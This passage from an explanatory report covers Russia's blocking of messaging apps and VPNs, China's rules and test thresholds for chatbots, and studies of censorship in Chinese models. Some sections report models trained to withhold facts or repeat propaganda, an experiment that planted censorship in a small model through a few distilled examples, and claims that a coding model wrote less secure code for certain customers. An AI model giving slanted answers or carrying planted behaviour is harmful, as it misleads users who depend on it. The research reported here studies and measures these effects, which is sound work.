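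Telegram followed a similar course, but more slowly, and through March 2026 the block seemed to be failing. Figures from the ratings company Mediascope, cited by OSW, show that Telegram lost only about 1.5% of its users in the first quarter of 2026 and still had more than 94 million. Meduza's *49% of Russians still read Telegram channels despite blocking, Levada poll finds* (2026) reports that in late March, when the app was almost entirely blocked, 49% of Russians told Levada they read Telegram channels at least once a week.

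Four months later it looked more successful. Levada Center's *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026), a survey of where Russians get their news, found that 13% named Telegram channels, down 15 percentage points since February. This question is narrower than the one about reading channels every week, so the 13% is not comparable with the 49%, but the fall since February comes from a single series. People who keep an app to message friends may stop browsing it for news when every visit means switching on a VPN.

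The state also offered a replacement, its favoured messaging app MAX. It had 77.5 million monthly users by February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and some people reported that they could not open the government services portal without it. WhatsApp lost 9 million users between January and February, while Telegram lost only 280,000. By July, channels on MAX were as common a source of news as channels on Telegram. This is a substantial gain for a government that cares about what most people read, even if tens of millions of people know how to evade the block.

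### The cost to users and the contest over VPNs

Using a VPN became a daily nuisance. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes a Moscow designer who turns her VPN on to message friends on WhatsApp, turns it off to buy a train ticket, and keeps MAX on a second phone because she fears it could track her. In MAR Consult's survey, 30% said the new restrictions had made VPNs much harder to use, and only 16% had noticed no effect. The most common complaints were dropped connections, having to find a new service, and slow speeds, but only 8% of all respondents had given up using a VPN.

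Levada Center's *Проблемы с мобильным интернетом, блокировка мессенджеров, нехватка бензина* (2026), a survey from August, found that 63% of respondents had had trouble with messaging apps in the previous month. 20% said that such trouble had made their lives seriously harder, compared with 32% for petrol shortages. The share who had trouble with messaging apps had fallen by 11 percentage points since March, perhaps because people had found working VPNs or moved to apps that the state did not block. Separately from the app blocks, the security services were shutting down mobile internet in whole regions, saying that Ukrainian drones could use it to navigate.

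Some of the harm fell on the state and on Russian companies. In April 2026, banks, online shops and government offices began turning away visitors who had a VPN switched on. Internet traffic to the retailer Wildberries fell 10% at the same time. Putin's approval rating, as measured by the state pollster VTsIOM, fell from 75.1% in February to 65.6% in April. Observers widely blamed the internet restrictions for part of this drop, along with rising prices, taxes and fatigue with the war. In April Putin told legislators that concentrating on bans alone was counterproductive.

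The government nevertheless kept making VPNs harder to use. Its main tool is filtering equipment that a law in effect since 2019 requires every Russian telecommunications operator to install. The equipment blocks connections that show patterns typical of VPN traffic. Newer VPN methods, such as VLESS, disguise the traffic as an ordinary secure visit to a website, and developers often publish an update soon after each new block. In 2025 the government set Roskomnadzor the target of blocking VPNs with 92% effectiveness by 2030. Kolomychenko doubts that the target means much, because it is vague enough to let officials justify their spending whatever the result. Kolomychenko expects a war of attrition that neither side clearly wins.

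Russia has not made it illegal for an individual to use a VPN, but it has made doing so harder and more expensive. This is close to what Margaret Roberts means by censorship that works like a tax. In 2025 Russia banned advertisements for VPNs and made VPN use an aggravating circumstance in some crimes. In 2026 it ordered mobile operators to disable a popular way of paying for VPNs through Apple accounts. The Digital Development Ministry also wants to make mobile internet much more expensive for VPN users.

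VPN blocking tightened again around the parliamentary elections of September 2026. Ten VPN services reported tighter blocking the following week, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). One had to replace eight servers in five days, and two others said Roskomnadzor had blocked the addresses of all their servers. Kozlyuk saw this as part of a campaign that had been building since early August, but said some services had noticed no increase. At the start of December, Antipov's *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов* ("One minute for 19 IP addresses", 2026) reported that VPN administrators were seeing blocks arrive faster.

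Russia's budget for the next three years sets aside a record sum of nearly 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering, Meduza (2026) reported in October. Later that month, Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* described a proposal to send all foreign internet traffic through the filtering equipment. If this works, it would affect people who have so far kept their access, so the Russian figures for 2026 may not hold for 2027.

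### From Instagram to political news

Most Russians who install a VPN want their apps back, but the VPN also gives them access to everything else the state blocks. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts (2018) studied this side effect in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*. On 29 September 2014, during large pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram, where photographs of the protests were spreading. Until then, people on the mainland had used Instagram freely, mostly for pictures unrelated to politics.

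Hobbs and Roberts studied millions of actions by social media users in China before and after the block. Roughly half of the users they tracked kept using Instagram, which now required a VPN. Many of these new VPN users then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. They began to follow Chinese political activists, discuss the protests and read censored Wikipedia pages. The block cut Instagram's audience, but it also gave a large group of people with little previous interest in politics a reason to learn how to get past the firewall.

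This seems to conflict with the Beijing experiment, in which students with a free VPN mostly ignored foreign news. Three differences may explain it. People who join Twitter or Facebook see political posts in a feed they open for other reasons, whereas a newspaper's website reaches only those who choose to visit it. The Instagram block also came during a political crisis, and the protests themselves would have caused some of the interest in politics. Finally, Instagram had so many users in China that even a small minority turning to politics would be a noticeable number of people. The Beijing experiment measured what a typical student did, and a typical Instagram user may have done much the same.

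Roberts calls this a gateway effect. It depends on the block being sudden. People who have never used a foreign service do not miss it, and the next generation may grow up with the domestic one. China's older blocks on Twitter and Facebook produced no comparable rush until 2014, when Instagram users had another reason to get a VPN.

### When people go to the trouble

Regular users already want the blocked service, unlike most of the Beijing students, but many Russians in the audiences for YouTube and Telegram news still gave up. Whether regular users persist seems to depend largely on what else is available. Chinese scientists had no publicly available domestic chatbot for most of 2023, and a badly written English abstract can harm a career, whereas Russian viewers had Rutube and television. None of these studies varied the quality of the substitutes while holding everything else constant,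 so this explanation rests on comparing very different cases.

A VPN has to work every time someone uses it, so Russia can wear its users down with slow connections and dead servers. An open-weight model takes most of the effort at the start, because people only need to obtain it once. After that it runs offline, so filtering equipment cannot slow it, and a friend can pass it on by copying the files. How many people make that initial effort is a separate question.

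If a government suddenly blocked a chatbot that people used every day and offered nothing comparable, it should therefore expect many of them to look for another way to use a chatbot. Most would probably try a VPN before a local model, because a VPN would let them keep using the service they know. People would lose much less that they value if the government let domestic chatbots write code, translate and help with homework, and restricted only what they say about politics.

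## China's rules for public chatbots

People in China can use domestic chatbots for most everyday purposes. Ablove and colleagues cite a 2024 count of more than 600 million users and 188 approved providers. The state restricts what the chatbots write by making the companies that run them responsible for it. The main rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven central government bodies issued it in July 2023, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

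Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, as well as "fake and harmful information". Companies elsewhere also train their models not to promote terrorism, but the ban on harming the nation's image is broad enough to cover ordinary criticism of the government.

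Article 9 treats the provider as the producer of whatever its service generates. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop and remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If users break the law through the service, the provider must restrict them or cut them off, keep the records and report the violations.

Article 17 also requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Under Article 21, regulators apply the penalties in existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, as the article sets no fines of its own. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings and order corrections. They can suspend a service if the provider refuses or the case is serious, and some violations can lead to prosecution.

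### The test a model has to pass

A national standard sets numerical requirements for these general duties. The current version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its code, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but it is meant to support the filing process. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it.

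The standard lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and copyright infringement. Its assessment appendix describes the materials a provider should prepare and the results it should reach.

| Material | Minimum size | Updated | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of sensitive keywords | 10,000 | Weekly | – |
| Test questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
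| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly | It refuses no more than 5% |

Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the main bank and at least 300 from each of the other two. The questions that a model should answer must cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions, because the model must give acceptable answers to some of them. This may help explain why DeepSeek's R1 repeats official positions more often than it refuses to answer.

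The 90% requirement applies to the model's own output, before any other software has processed it. A company cannot meet it by putting a strict filter in front of an unrestricted model, so it has to train the model to comply. If the company later publishes that model's weights, the published model will have the same training. However, the standard does not require a company to publish the same version it tested.

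Providers must also sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and leave it out if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

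### Filing and enforcement

By early 2024 the CAC had approved 40 models and applications under the filing system, according to Yu in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*. By December 2025 more than 700 products had completed the process, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). In July 2023, the month before the Measures took effect, the authorities reportedly ordered at least two websites to stop offering generative AI without meeting the legal requirements.

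The CAC also runs periodic campaigns, including a three-month one that began on 30 April 2025, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). By June, regulators had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items and closed more than 3,700 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). Much of this enforcement concerned face-swapping, voice-cloning and unlabelled AI content.

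Shanghai's regulator pursued unregistered AI services and tools that digitally undress people in photographs. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that the city's crackdown took down about 2,700 AI agents and removed more than 820,000 posts. If the national totals include these figures, a few large platforms based in Shanghai accounted for most of the national totals.

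A four-month campaign that began in April 2026 focused more on the models. Its first phase targeted companies that had not filed their models, had weak security reviews or used unsafe training data, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reports that by July the authorities had removed more than 14,000 AI products and nine open-source datasets. The datasets stand out because developers publish them for others to build on, whereas the campaign otherwise dealt mainly with services, posts and accounts.

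### What five chatbots blocked

Enforcement totals that mix deepfakes with political content do not show how much chatbots censor. Ablove and colleagues measured one part of this censorship directly by testing 80 sensitive questions in three language versions. The table counts a question as blocked if the service's filters stopped it in at least one of five runs.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Where it blocked most often |
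|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | Answers (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | Answers (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | Answers (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | Questions (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | Questions (89%) |

These figures count only blocks by the separate filters, not replies in which the model itself refused or repeated an official position. Doubao's low count therefore does not mean that it answered the other questions frankly.

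All five services blocked slightly more in Chinese than in English overall, but this did not hold for every subject. Qwen's question filter stopped two of the three English questions about disputed sovereignty, but Qwen usually answered the same two in full when the researchers asked them in Chinese.

Filters on questions were more consistent than filters on answers because a repeated question has the same wording each time, while the model's answers vary. The answer filters were most reliable on questions that almost always led to a forbidden subject. When the researchers asked Baidu-Chat about sources of tension between the United States and China, it tended to mention territorial disputes in the South China Sea, and the filter stopped the answer in at least four runs out of five in every language.

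Web search also complicates censorship because it can bring in text the developer never screened. Seven of the 33 websites that appeared most often in the results, including Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, are inaccessible from mainland China. Kimi, DeepSeek and Baidu-Chat sometimes blocked a reply after searching but before answering, and Baidu-Chat could also stop partway through the search. DeepSeek gave an unblocked reply to 22% of the questions for which it completed a search, compared with 88% of those for which it didn't search. DeepSeek may have searched mainly on the more sensitive questions, so searching did not necessarily cause the blocks.

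Blocked material often reached the user's computer anyway. Chatbots send an answer in pieces, and a filter may identify a problem only after most of the text has been sent. The text that DeepSeek and Qwen sent before a block was on average almost as long as a normal answer. Baidu-Chat sent the complete answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. When a service blocked an answer after a search, it had already sent the list of links, which for Kimi averaged 27 per question.

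Few users would know how to recover the hidden text from their browser's traffic, so this leak probably does little to weaken censorship for the general public. A more visible flaw is that some answers briefly appeared on screen before an error message replaced them. In Margaret Roberts's experiment, people who encountered an obvious block kept looking for information on the subject, and a vanishing answer might lead users to do the same.

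The researchers ran their main tests from the United States and found similar blocking in shorter checks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. They did not test from mainland China, where the services might behave differently. The companies also update their chatbots often.

### Why companies filter models that already refuse

The same experiment shows how unreliable trained behaviour can be. Questions that drew a stock refusal from the model itself did so in only about three out of five runs on average. When asked in Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had been dismissed, Qwen described his removal as a normal rotation of officials in one run, but mentioned his dismissal and reports of an extramarital affair in the other four.

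Ablove and colleagues consider training an ideal tool for the Chinese government in principle, because a model can give the official answer without any sign that another answer was blocked. But a 90% pass rate still allows up to 100 unacceptable answers per 1,000 test questions, and filters can catch some of those.

The standard requires providers to check what users type, using keywords, classification models or similar means, and to suspend or otherwise restrict people who repeatedly enter illegal material. Filters are also faster to change than models. After a scandal or a protest, a company can add a name to a keyword list at once, whereas retraining and retesting a model takes longer.

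### Publishing weights and private use

The Measures do not mention publishing weights. Article 2 limits their scope to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A person who downloads a model and uses it privately is not providing a service, so the duties to file, filter and report do not apply. On the same reading, they do not apply to a developer that only publishes weights. But most well-known Chinese developers also run public chatbots, which they do have to file.

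The exemption ends when someone turns a downloaded model into a public service. Just Security describes a Chinese court case about a company that modified an open-source model and offered it directly to users. The court found that the company had a duty of care over what the model generated, partly because it profited from the content. Other laws still apply to private users, so posting a call to overthrow the government is illegal whether or not a model wrote it.

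Two existing rules come closer to covering local models. China's 2023 provisions on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media, apply both to services and to the companies that give them technical support, according to an overview by the law firm Han Kun (2026). The provisions might cover a developer that supplies a model to a chatbot company, but it is much less clear that they would cover one that uploads weights for anyone to use.

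The other is a part of the national standard that covers models running on a user's own device. The provider must activate the service through official channels, install a module that keeps logs and checks the model's output against a keyword list, and update that list whenever the device goes online. A July bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree (2026) lists seven AI services running on phones that had completed filing. A model that runs locally may therefore still be filtered. But these duties fall on the provider of a finished product, so someone who installs published weights with independent software gets no such module.

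Later rules have not closed this gap. China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article sets no detailed duties for companies. The legislature included a general AI law in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft.

The closest China comes to a rule on publication is a set of export controls, proposed in October 2026, that would cover large language models. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models online, but the state would oversee transfers of the underlying technology. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The controls would not regulate what someone in China asks a model at home.

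### Would local models help dissidents?

The lack of a rule on private use might let people use local models to help them organise against the Communist Party. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, argued in Tech Policy Press in August 2026 that this risk is unlikely to make Beijing restrict open-weight releases. To reach many people in China, a dissident has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor users, so the authorities could probably trace any attempt to mobilise people, whether or not AI had helped. Webster adds that published models already have some political training, and that running the most capable ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Discontent too widespread for the state to suppress would threaten the government with or without AI.

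Webster's strongest point is that a local model can write a leaflet but can't distribute it, and platform controls still apply to the person who does. The Beijing experiment also supports him. Most students who could read uncensored news chose not to, and those who did read it passed little of it on to their roommates.

His point about hardware is weaker. Someone who wants to know about the 1989 massacre does not need the most capable model, and a small one that Fortune ran on a laptop answered questions about it. It is also hard to know what officials think. They may see a political risk but accept it for the commercial and diplomatic benefits that Webster also describes.

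The opposing case is about people who read in private, who are not affected by identity checks on public platforms. In *Why the Chinese Government Taught AI to Lie*, the software engineer Pete Warden recalls wondering how the government would keep forbidden information from its citizens when models could run locally, "with no internet queries to block". Using a local model also avoids surveillance, whereas asking a public chatbot a sensitive question can lead to a suspended account or a report to the authorities. This could matter a great deal to journalists and activists, the main targets of intimidation.

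Private reading could also have delayed effects. In a crisis, the government can shut down a chatbot or block more VPNs, but it cannot shut down models already on people's computers. What people know may influence whether discontent spreads, so Webster's observation that mass discontent would be dangerous anyway does not fully answer this concern. During the Wuhan lockdown, after all, people who got past the firewall also read about Tiananmen.

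But those readers had access to current news and to other people, which an offline model doesn't provide. Webster is therefore probably right that local models pose little threat as a means of organising. They seem more likely to help a few people learn privately about subjects that would be risky to raise on a public chatbot, provided the models will answer questions about them. Warden has become less hopeful about that, because Chinese developers proved able to train a model to withhold facts in its training data.

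## DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen run outside the company's service

Downloading a model gets rid of the company's service-side filters, but how much censorship this removes varies greatly between models. Naseh and colleagues tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, outside their makers' chatbots, using 10,030 English prompts chosen because R1 censored them. R1's censorship was in its weights. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the prompts but was much stricter in Alibaba's own web chatbot, so most of its censorship came from the service.

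### The prompts that R1 censored

To find the prompts, the researchers began with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but were saved by China Digital Times, a media organisation that monitors censorship. They sorted the subjects into 96 categories of people, historical events and broader topics. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 1,164 candidate questions, and also searched two large collections of Twitter and Reddit posts for questions people had asked. The questions from those posts made up about 90% of the final set. The researchers removed any prompt that any of three American models flagged as harmful, so that ordinary safety refusals would not count as censorship. They kept the rest only if R1 censored them.

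Because of that last step, the 10,030 prompts can't show how often R1 censors its answers. To measure this, the researchers had another model write 30 new questions in each of the 96 categories. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's economic campaign that ended in famine. The categories came from material that censors had already removed, so these rates show how R1 handles forbidden subjects and are a poor guide to how it handles politics in general.

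Of R1's censored answers to the original prompts, 97.3% were stock statements that praised China or repeated its official position without answering the question. In the other 2.7%, R1 openly declined to answer. In both cases, it left out the written reasoning it normally produces before an answer.

R1's training affected its answers to direct questions far more than its work on other tasks. The researchers asked R1 to summarise or translate English translations of the censored articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no censorship in either task. Someone who already has a censored text can therefore use R1 to summarise or translate it, but R1 will probably give the government's position when asked about the subject directly.

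This kind of censorship had persisted in a privately run model at least once before R1, which Naseh and colleagues call the first case they know of. In June 2024, Willison (2024) described tests that Leonard Lin had run on Qwen 2, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When Lin asked about Taiwan's political status, the model replied that Taiwan had never been a country. When he asked it to tell him about Taiwan, it described the island as self-governed since 1949.

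### Smaller models trained on R1's output

DeepSeek made its six smaller models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1, a method called distillation. Distillation passed on almost none of the censorship. Depending on the model, 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts got a censored answer, and most of those were about the Tiananmen Square massacre. This explains why Fortune could get answers about the massacre from a distilled model on a laptop.

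DeepSeek may have included few political examples in the training data. Naseh and colleagues tested whether distillation could transfer censorship by training a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and adding some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these added, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82%, or 98.5% when all ten gave the same flat refusal. The model's scores on mathematics and science tests hardly fell.

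As side effects, the model also began to censor other sensitive subjects and sometimes skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions. The experiment covered only one subject and one base model, but it suggests that a developer who wanted to pass censorship on to smaller models could do so cheaply.

The low figures for QwQ-32B and the distilled models cover only refusals and stock replies. Naseh and colleagues would not have counted a reasoned answer that leaned towards Beijing's position. Later Qwen models may well lean that way. According to China Media Project (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3 models are broadly trained to give positive information about China as well as to refuse sensitive requests.

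In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) reports a wider comparison by the benchmarking company Vals AI, which asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open questions. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, but often endorsed official positions. But when asked whether China violates human rights, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and pointed to documentation by the United Nations and others.

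### Nine models and 145 questions

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones. Its 145 questions about Chinese politics came from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Wikipedia pages that China had once blocked individually. Thirty were on less sensitive subjects that people can discuss in China. The researchers asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, but could not complete that many with Baidu's Ernie Bot. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

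| Model | Year tested | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | About 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | About 36% | About 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | About 8% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0–2.8% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

Among the American models, an uncensored derivative of Llama 2 had the highest refusal rate. Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it was missing, or if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". They called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist who was arrested.

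Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the premise of the question, and others evaded the question. One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. This may have been an ordinary error caused by a lack of information about him, though censorship of the Chinese web could explain that lack.

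DeepSeek's refusal rate of 36% seems low beside R1's near-total censorship of forbidden subjects, partly because Pan and Xu asked some milder questions. They also did not count stock official statements as refusals, and those made up nearly all of R1's censored answers. Some of these statements would have counted as inaccurate instead, and DeepSeek had the highest rate of inaccuracy. Pan and Xu also reached the models through APIs, so their results may include the effects of service-side filters. The results are better evidence of how Chinese models respond when companies offer them as a service than of how downloaded copies respond on a user's own computer.

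It is harder to show why the Chinese models refused more. They may have learned from Chinese web text that was already censored, or their developers may have had fewer resources or different customers. If the training text were the main cause, the same model should refuse much less often in English. Every model refused less often in English, but that difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The test is imperfect, because a model that learned mostly from Chinese text could have the same gaps in its knowledge when it answers in English.

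The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much narrower on the 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models did not refuse simply because they were worse or built for a different market. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model tested in a version released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, refused least. Its early release may explain this, as may its origins in a university.

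Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. Regulation is a likely cause, given the duties China places on providers, but the study can't measure how much of the gap it accounts for.

### Asking in another language

Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts to test whether R1's censorship depended on the language. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi, which shows that its training carried over imperfectly to other languages. The rate in English was 100% only because the researchers had selected prompts that R1 censored in English, so the figures do not show that R1 is stricter in English than in Chinese.

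Lin tested Qwen 2 and found over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese than in English, the opposite of Pan and Xu's result. But this does not necessarily mean the model is more open in Chinese, because the replies varied widely in tone and some were lectures or nationalist propaganda.

American models' answers also change with the language of the prompt. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that researchers got more Beijing-friendly answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese than in English. China's content rules do not bind the companies that made those models, so the more likely source is the state media text that Waight and colleagues found in training data. Ozerov found the same pattern in most of the models that Vals AI tested, but the differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models.

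Vals AI also told models which country they were working in. Chinese models were generally less favourable to Beijing when told that a company in the United States was using them. The models may therefore be adjusting their answers to the likely audience. If so, someone in China who asks a local model a question in simplified Chinese may get an answer closer to the official line than a foreign researcher who tests the same files in English.

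### Altered copies

Perplexity's R1-1776 was an early attempt to remove this behaviour by further training. Naseh and colleagues sent it their 10,030 prompts through Perplexity's own service and found none of the refusals or stock statements they had found in R1.

R1-1776's answers were not always correct, though. Naseh and colleagues had also found a way to make the original R1 answer, so they compared the two models on 600 prompts, using two OpenAI models to judge accuracy. One judge picked the original's answer in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. In one answer, R1-1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. According to one of the judges, he had signed the manifesto but not written it, and he had not been a student leader. This is only moderate evidence that the extra training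 made R1 less accurate, because the researchers relied on AI judges and were comparing Perplexity's model with their own technique.

More altered models appeared in the autumn of 2026, most of them based on Qwen. A news article, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), describes tests by two companies that publish such models, Interpretic AI and Hirundo. Interpretic put Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese to the original Qwen3.8-27B and an altered copy. Another language model classified 98 of the original's answers to 113 sensitive questions as censored, compared with 4 of the altered copy's. Hirundo used 500 of its own questions to test Qwen3-Coder, a programming model. The share of answers that showed censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% in the original to 4.0% in the altered version.

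Two more results come from the makers' own announcements. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) gives Hirundo's figures for another Qwen model. *Introducing Arete-27B* (Nous Research, 2026) presents the company's altered version of Qwen3.8-27B, which Interpretic had also altered.

| Company | Original model | What the company counted | Original | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
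| Interpretic | Qwen3.8-27B | Censored answers to 113 questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Nous Research | Qwen3.8-27B | Answers that took Beijing's position, on 803 prompts in English | 22% | 0.9% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder | Censorship, bias or propaganda, on its own 500 questions | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Censored or Party-aligned answers, on its own 500 questions | 89.8% | 2.8% |

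All three companies tested their own products, and a large drop helps advertise them. Hirundo's business includes evaluating and fixing open-weight models for other organisations. Interpretic did not name the model that judged the answers or say whether anyone had checked a sample by hand, and it published no paper or code. The news article reported finding no outside replication of Interpretic's or Hirundo's results, and no response from the Qwen team, by 1 November. Interpretic warns that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct.

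Nous Research published its test questions and training data, so others can repeat its work. It also had the answers graded for accuracy. *Arete-27B* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, reports that the average score rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5, still well below full marks. It also reports that all the test and training prompts were in English, so the results don't show how the model answers in Chinese. Nous Research said it aimed to reinforce "Western values", so someone who switches to its model is choosing a different set of political preferences, which they may want.

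The starting figures also vary widely between tests and between models, so no single figure measures how censored Qwen is. Qwen3.8-27B scored 87% in Interpretic's test and 22% in Nous Research's, which used a different language, different questions and a different definition of failure. On Hirundo's single set of questions, one Qwen model scored nearly twice as high as the other.

The falls are more consistent. Each was above 90%, and grading errors would have to be very large to produce that in every test. Vals AI, which had not made the altered models, also found that answers from some altered versions of Qwen leaned less towards Beijing and endorsed its positions less often. But Ozerov adds that the original lean can still appear in the answers. The alterations probably work, though perhaps less completely than their makers' tests suggest.

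### The app, the plain download and the altered copy

Someone who uses a Chinese company's app gets both the trained model and the filters around it, even in the United States, where Ablove and colleagues ran their main tests. For its report *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders tested the DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba chatbots in simplified Chinese, with the accounts' location set to New York. It found that all three kept strictly to official narratives.

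How much more a user learns by downloading an unmodified model depends on the model. QwQ-32B discussed most of what its web version blocked, while R1 still gave official statements on most forbidden subjects.

Pan and Xu think censorship matters most for users who know little about politics. People who already know about a sensitive event often ask about it just to test the model, but someone looking for basic background can't easily notice what the answer leaves out. Censorship also affects questions that aren't openly political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao. Vals AI found that in routine tasks some models, including a recent image model from OpenAI, used official Chinese terms that implied Taiwan was part of China.

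Trained behaviour can also affect the code that a downloaded model writes. In Hirundo's tests, Qwen3-Coder built the same web service for different customers. Ready-made attacks could break into 70% of the versions for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Hirundo chose this task because it showed the clearest gap among the 11 it had tried on a small scale, and it says it cannot tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose. If the gap is real, running the model privately would not remove it.

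Many people use a downloaded model without knowing it, because other companies have built products on it. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports Hirundo's tests of small models, several based on Qwen, that decide which requests a larger AI system may handle. On a 100-point scale of how much a request deserves restriction, one model from Perplexity rated requests about China 16 points higher than comparable requests about other places. Hirundo altered 17 such models and reports that this reduced the bias by between 46% and 82%, a smaller improvement than it reports for chatbots. These are again the company's own figures for its own product.

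An altered copy will answer almost any political question, but users have to want one enough to look for it, and they have to trust whoever altered it. Knowing about censorship did not lead most of the Beijing students to read foreign news, and it may not lead most people to replace a model either.

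## Running a model at home: cost, supply and number of users

A local model gets around censorship only for people who can obtain the file and have a computer that can run it. Memory is usually the obstacle, because a model runs much more slowly unless all its weights fit in fast memory.

### How much memory a model needs

The size of a model depends on how many weights, or parameters, it has and how many bits of storage each one takes:

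size in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Many developers publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 gigabytes (GB). Few home computers have that much memory to spare. Quantisation rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits, which shrinks the file with some loss of accuracy. At 5 to 5.5 bits per weight, the same model takes about 17 to 18.5 GB.

The table applies the formula in reverse to three published files. The sizes of the first two come from *Survival LLM*, the website of a free app that runs a model and a reference library offline. The third size comes from *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*, a hobbyist newsletter piece (Bartlett, 2026).

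| Model | Parameters | File size | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 4.2 8B | 8 billion | 6 GB | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 18 GB | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large 4, smallest version | About 1 trillion | 233 GB | 1.9 |

The app installs the Granite model on computers with 16 to 31 GB of memory and the Qwen model on Macs with 32 to 96 GB. Bartlett considers Mistral Large 4 a model for servers even at under two bits per weight. Some leading open-weight models are even larger. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has 1.7 trillion parameters and would take up 850 GB at four bits per parameter.

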